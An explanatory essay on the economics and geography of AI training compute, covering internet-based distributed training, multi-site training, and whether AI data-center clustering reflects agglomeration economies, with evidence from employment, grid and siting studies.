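A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take 5,000 years with standard synchronization. Companies such as Prime Intellect therefore use DiLoCo and send their results in fewer bits. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and took 6×10^22 operations to train. Its contributors trained independently for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronized for 7 minutes.

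Epoch AI thinks a combination of such methods could work at frontier scale, but doubts that the organizers can gather enough computers. At the end of 2025, the organizers' largest training runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The biggest active network, Templar, had about 1/300 of the training capacity of the Fairwater Atlanta data center.

Past projects give a rough idea of how large such a network could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest collaborative computing project so far. At its peak, it could have completed a training run of about 2×10^25 operations in 100 days, 4% of Grok 4's total. The Bitcoin network is much larger. Its hardware and buildings are worth about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3×10^27 operations. But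 Bitcoin pays its participants, and a training project would need a comparable incentive.

Internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, internet-based runs would catch up around the middle of 2031, but they would lose efficiency as they grew. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a network of 10,000 participants would need six times as many operations as a single data center to produce an equally good model. The largest AI companies can afford more efficient data centers, so they have little reason to train over the internet.

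The date depends heavily on the frontier continuing to grow. If the largest runs stayed at Grok 4's size, internet-based training, growing at its recent pace, could close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. But it would have to grow well beyond the size of Folding@home.

### When companies would spread out

A company that trains across several sites under its own control faces no such shortage of computers, but it is unclear when a company would need to do this. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected single sites to remain the norm for two years, while Microsoft wrote that large training jobs were "quickly outpacing the power and space constraints of a single facility".

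Microsoft has a commercial interest in this claim, since it sells access to its network of sites. But Li and colleagues at Meta similarly write that power limits keep single locations from supporting hundreds of thousands of chips that train in step, which forces Meta to expand across regions. That may be true of many places, but Colossus 2 already has hundreds of thousands of chips, and according to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed only a small part of such a site. So far, the public evidence favors Epoch AI's forecast, although companies may have trained across regions without announcing it.

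Epoch AI expects companies to secure as much power as they can at each site and to link distant sites only when they have no other option. It predicts single sites for runs of up to about a gigawatt. For runs above 10 GW, it expects companies to favor a network of sites that each have between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. It is less definite about the range in between, but thinks developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites before spreading out.

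The reasons for spreading out mostly concern the grid. Requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for one huge customer that might go bankrupt, since smaller customers are easier to replace. Even the highest-capacity lines in the US carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. By contrast, Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing US grid could supply another 76 GW to data centers that agreed to reduce their power use for about 22 hours a year. That capacity is scattered across the country, so a company would need many sites to use much of it.

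Some developers still hope to avoid spreading training over distant sites. Crusoe, which built Stargate Abilene, says its planned 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming could eventually grow to 10 GW. If it does, even a run as large as the one in Epoch AI's design could fit on a single campus.

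## Whether the clustering is agglomeration

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall gave three reasons why firms in the same industry gain from being near one another. Specialized suppliers set up close to their customers. Skilled workers and the employers who need them find each other easily. Knowledge spreads until the secrets of the trade "are as it were in the air". Marshall called these gains *external* economies because they depend on the rest of the industry, unlike *internal* economies, which come from a firm's own size and organization.

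In a 2004 survey, the economists Gilles Duranton and Diego Puga regrouped the gains from agglomeration into sharing, matching and learning. Firms share the cost of facilities too large for any one of them, such as an airport. Employers and workers find better matches in a larger local market, as do buyers and suppliers. People learn from others who work nearby.

### A test for agglomeration

A simple formula separates these gains from economies of scale:

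output = *A* × *f*(the firm's own inputs)

Here *f* describes what a firm gets from its own chips, power and workers, and *A* is a multiplier for everything else that affects its productivity. Economies of scale are a property of *f*. Agglomeration occurs only if *A* rises with what other firms have nearby. If the inputs are measured in dollars, the formula also covers savings, such as a cheaper power line.

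The difficulty is that natural advantage raises *A* too. Glenn Ellison and Edward Glaeser showed in 1997 why a map of an industry can't separate the two. In their model, apart from a constant that depends on the sizes of the regions:

expected concentration = γ + (1 − γ) × *H*

γ = natural advantage + spillovers − (natural advantage × spillovers)

*H* is the sum of the squared plant shares of the industry's employment, so it is high when a few plants are very large. For data centers, which employ few people, IT power would be a better measure of size. Natural advantage and spillovers (gains from neighbors) each have a strength between 0 and 1. If one has a strength of 0.3 and the other 0.1, γ is 0.37 regardless of which is stronger, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the map.

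The formula also shows that an industry with a few huge plants looks concentrated even when γ is zero and the owners choose locations at random. Colossus 2 alone gives Tennessee 8% of the IT power that Epoch AI tracks. In a 1999 follow-up, Ellison and Glaeser estimated that a short list of natural advantages explained about a fifth of the concentration of US manufacturing, and they suspected that a full list would explain at least half.

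No published study seems to have applied this test to AI training sites. The classification below is therefore reasoned from the definitions, with support from studies of data centers in general.

### Why a single site doesn't qualify

One company operates all the chips in a training run, so whatever it gains by putting them close together depends on its own inputs. The gain is therefore part of *f* and, in Marshall's terms, internal.

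Clustering is only a limited economy of scale. At 35% utilization, 100,000 H100e perform 3.5×10^19 operations a second. Two separate sites with 50,000 each, training two different models, perform the same total. Adding chips to a site doesn't make the existing ones faster, and in very large runs it eventually slows them down. Closeness matters only if the developer wants all 100,000 chips to work on one model, because a slow link between two sites might then halve their output. The developer values the large run because it expects one model trained with all the compute to be worth more than two trained with half each. With good enough links between sites, it could do that run without a large site.

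Computers could produce real agglomeration if they ran many separate agents that gained from interacting with one another. The economist Robin Hanson describes such a world in *The Age of Em* (2016). Its inhabitants are "ems", software emulations of human brains, and Hanson expects most of them to crowd into a few dense cities so that they can interact quickly. He thinks a typical em might run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. If two such ems were 10 kilometers apart, a signal would take 100 microseconds to travel through fiber and back, which would feel to them like a tenth of a second. Between Texas and New York, the round trip would take 25 milliseconds and feel like 25 seconds.

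Chips in a training run also lose time when signals have far to travel, but one company places all the chips and keeps the whole gain from putting them close together, so it can take that whole gain into account. Each em, or each firm that employs ems, chooses its own location. A newcomer makes the city more useful to everyone already there but isn't paid for that benefit, and so may ignore it.

### The case for agglomeration across a region

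Agglomeration is more plausible between companies. A transmission line, gas pipeline or long fiber route costs almost as much to build for one site as for three. If three companies split the cost of a $600 million line, each saves nearly $400 million compared with building its own.

Construction workers are another shared resource. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) reports that data centers have brought mostly short-term construction jobs, except in dense clusters such as Northern Virginia and, more recently, Texas. Workers there can move quickly from one site to the next. This is Marshall's pooled labor, and it also helps the builders, who can hire crews that have built data centers before.

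Experience may be worth even more if it saves time. If having already dealt with a large data center let a utility and a permitting office save the owners of Stargate Abilene three months, the owners would gain almost $1.6 billion, at about $520 million a month. That is 5% of the site's capital cost. Nobody has measured how much time companies save this way.

Learning is the weakest part of the case for agglomeration. A large campus typically employs only 50 to 200 operations staff, and the researchers who design the models mostly work elsewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so any knowledge that spreads between firms is more likely to spread there than in Abilene.

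A shared resource counts as agglomeration only if other companies in the cluster helped create it. A gas field doesn't qualify, but a pipeline does if an earlier data center paid for it and left capacity for the next one. A large substation that a utility built decades ago for a steel mill is treated here as a natural advantage, even though people made it.

Such substations are scarce. Bahar and Wright (2026) write in *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* that operators look for power before almost anything else. They found that only 868 of the about 3,000 US counties without a large data center have a substation of at least 345 kilovolts, the usual minimum for a modern campus. When so few places are suitable, companies can end up near each other without seeking to.

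### Companies that build side by side

In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe is building an expansion for Microsoft next to the campus it built for Oracle and OpenAI. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the expansion to reach 1.5 million H100 equivalents by November 2027, 50% more than Stargate Abilene had in late November 2026. Microsoft may well benefit from crews and a utility with experience of the first project. But Crusoe manages both projects, so some of any saving is its own economy of scale rather than agglomeration. The gas and open land that suited Oracle would also have suited Microsoft if Oracle had never come. Comparing Microsoft's costs and construction times in Abilene with those at an isolated Texas site would help show whether being near the first campus made a difference, but no such figures are public.

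New Albany, Ohio, is a better candidate for agglomeration, because four rivals chose the same suburb. Meta's Prometheus is close to data centers owned by Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Google's had about 210,000 H100e in January 2026. The later arrivals may have come because the utility had already built new power lines for the earlier ones, which would be agglomeration. Or all four may have come because a business park offered suitable land, which would be natural advantage. Epoch AI's records of owners and chips aren't enough to tell which, because the answer depends on who paid for the lines and when.

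SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, but Epoch AI lists its competitor Anthropic as the user. Anthropic also uses sites in Indiana, Mississippi and New York that belong to other companies. It appears to rent chips wherever it can get enough of them, and there is no sign that being near SpaceXAI makes those chips more productive. A rental market helps owners and users find each other whether or not they are close together.

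The evidence for agglomeration is good in Northern Virginia. The economist Shane Greenstein, interviewed for the Technology Policy Institute's *Shane Greenstein on Co-Invention and the Geography of AI Innovation* (2025), called Ashburn, Virginia, the only place in the US where data centers show anything like a network effect. Internet providers connected their networks at an early exchange point nearby, and two major fiber routes crossed in the area. Companies in the same building as many networks can exchange data with all of them directly, so each new network makes the location more valuable to the rest and raises *A* in the formula.

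Greenstein said there is little evidence that such exchange points attract other business, though one might expect them to, as railroad junctions once did. He suspected that a shortage of land and electricity kept Dallas, Chicago and Palo Alto from developing like Ashburn, but added, "I'm not sure anybody knows."

A training run gets little from this network effect. Nearly all its traffic is between the developer's own chips, and a finished trillion-parameter model takes up only about 2 terabytes. The locations of AI sites fit this. The national atlas that Bahar and Wright use lists 292 data centers in Virginia and 92 in Texas, but among the sites Epoch AI tracks, fifteen are in Texas and seven in Virginia. The comparison is rough, because the atlas counts individual facilities and Epoch AI counts whole campuses, most of them large. Still, if being near the Ashburn exchange were important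 for AI training, one would expect Virginia to lead in AI sites too.

### Studies of data centers

None of the economic studies isolates AI training sites. Most of their data come from ordinary cloud and internet data centers that opened before the AI boom.

In *Where the Cloud Rests*, Pan Fang and Greenstein (2025) studied where US data centers opened in 2018 and 2019. Companies that rent space to others favored dense cities, despite higher costs, to be near their customers. Cloud providers built in a few cheaper, less populated places and were more sensitive to the cost of inputs. Agglomeration predicts that firms will pay more to be near others, so the rental companies fit it well. The cloud providers, which resemble AI developers more closely, look more like firms seeking economies of scale and cheap power.

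#### Jobs in the host county

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Bahar and Wright studied 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. They compared each county with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of counties without a large data center whose employment had followed the same path before the opening. Six years after the opening, employment in the information sector was 22% higher than in the twin, a gain of about 500 jobs in the median county. The gain was 26% in counties with two or more large facilities, while counties with only one showed no clear gain.

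That pattern looks like agglomeration, but it may arise because better locations attract more data centers. The sample also leaves out Northern Virginia and other established hubs, where agglomeration is most likely.

Bahar and Wright have since revised their results. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* describes a larger sample of about 1,500 facilities, which they compare with 52 projects that companies announced and then canceled. This comparison accounts better for natural advantage, because companies had also chosen the canceled sites after searching for power, land and fiber. Employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications over the first decade, while wages did not change. In a typical county, the total came to only 100 to 200 jobs. The May version had put the gain in all private employment at about 4,400 jobs in the median county.

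A gain of 100 to 200 jobs is about as many people as one large campus employs, so the operator's own staff could account for most of it. In a separate note, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?*, Bahar and Wright (2026) attribute the county-level growth in data processing jobs to operators' own staff.

#### Other firms nearby

The same note contains the most direct evidence that other firms move closer to data centers. Bahar and Wright compared online job postings within 5 kilometers of data centers built by the largest cloud companies with postings in a ring 25 to 50 kilometers away, before and after each opening. They left out the cloud companies' own postings. Postings by other data-processing firms rose 184% in the inner area. Postings for pharmaceutical research, where employers have no reason to be near a data center, hardly changed.

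The estimate is based on only 17 data centers, and Bahar and Wright treat such figures as evidence of an effect's direction rather than its size. A new substation or fiber route could also have attracted both the large data center and the smaller firms. Job postings show where firms are hiring, but not whether they have become more productive.

If the effect is real, the benefit seems to go mainly to the smaller firms, which want a short connection to the large cloud company. The large company does not need them nearby. Microsoft has been building in Quincy, Washington, for about twenty years, and the note's map shows almost no other internet companies hiring there. Software publishers stayed in cities such as San Francisco and Seattle, where the talent already was, rather than moving toward new data centers.

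Serving AI models to users might create more agglomeration than training does. Bahar and Wright point to "inference zones", small data centers near large cloud sites that run AI models for customers who need fast responses. Many separate companies could benefit from an inference zone, so it resembles Hanson's city more than a training run does.

#### Cities, rural areas and power plants

Yue and Zeng, in *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, find that data centers bring larger gains to prosperous cities and towns than to rural areas. Georgia Tech reports that they found average increases of about 3.5% in the host county's employment and 5% in its wages. A larger effect in cities would fit agglomeration, since cities have more firms that can respond. But in the May version of their paper, Bahar and Wright found that total employment rose more in less populated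 counties (5.6%) than in more populated ones (3.3%). They also cite a 2024 study by Michael Hicks that found no measurable effect on total employment in Texas, the state with the most tracked AI sites.

Data centers may also cluster because they cause new power plants to be built, which then attract more data centers. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, tested whether data centers lead to new power plants, using county data from 2010 to 2024. "Agglomeration" in the title refers to the amount of data center floor area, not to gains from neighbors. Multiplying a county's floor area by about 2.7 was associated with 3 MW more new generating capacity, which is 0.25% of the power that the computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw. The relationship was negative in the Northeast.

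Ma argues that this timing rules out abundant power as the main reason for choosing a location. That doesn't follow, because a county may have had spare capacity for decades and added none just before a data center arrived, and the power may come from a plant in another county.

Settling the question requires measuring *A* itself. Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti did this in a 2010 study of large factories. They compared counties that won a factory with the runners-up, and found that existing plants in the winning counties became about 12% more productive within five years. A similar study of AI sites would test whether a company gets more computing for its money after a rival builds nearby.

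The research that does identify AI data centers has a different purpose. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that North America, Europe and the Asia–Pacific region will host over 90% of the leading firms' projected AI computing capacity. Clustering at the scale of continents provides little evidence about whether neighboring data centers benefit one another.

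### The costs of crowding

Neighboring data centers also compete for power. In PJM, the grid region that includes Virginia and most of Ohio, the cost of securing power supply rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year. Brookings attributes almost two-thirds of the increase, roughly $8 billion, to data centers. The region's 65 million people share the bill, so a company that builds there pays only part of the cost it adds. Each new request for a grid connection can also lengthen the queue.

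Higher grid costs haven't always raised household bills. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) reports that Virginia had the most data center growth of any state but close to the average change in residential electricity prices. States with more growth tended to have smaller percentage increases. Companies may prefer states where power stays cheap, which would be a natural advantage of those states.

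Local opposition has also grown. More than 100 communities have passed moratoriums on data centers, according to Brookings. In *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026), the consultancy Carbon Direct examined 46 canceled, stalled or withdrawn AI projects and found that opposition had ended more than $170 billion of planned investment.

Opposition to data centers doesn't clearly push projects toward either old clusters or new places. Fortune (2026) links the rise of national opposition groups to the spread of projects from markets such as Northern Virginia to rural communities. A county that already has data centers might be easier to deal with. But Virginia is reconsidering a data center tax exemption that cost it an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, so a long history with the industry doesn't guarantee continued support.

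If being near one another made companies much more productive, they would put up with high costs to stay in the crowded, established clusters, as banks do in Manhattan. Some do stay, and Google and Meta were still expanding around New Albany in 2026. But many of the largest projects are far from the old hubs. Meta is building Hyperion in rural Louisiana, and Epoch AI expected in June that it would reach 3.7 million H100e by the start of 2028.
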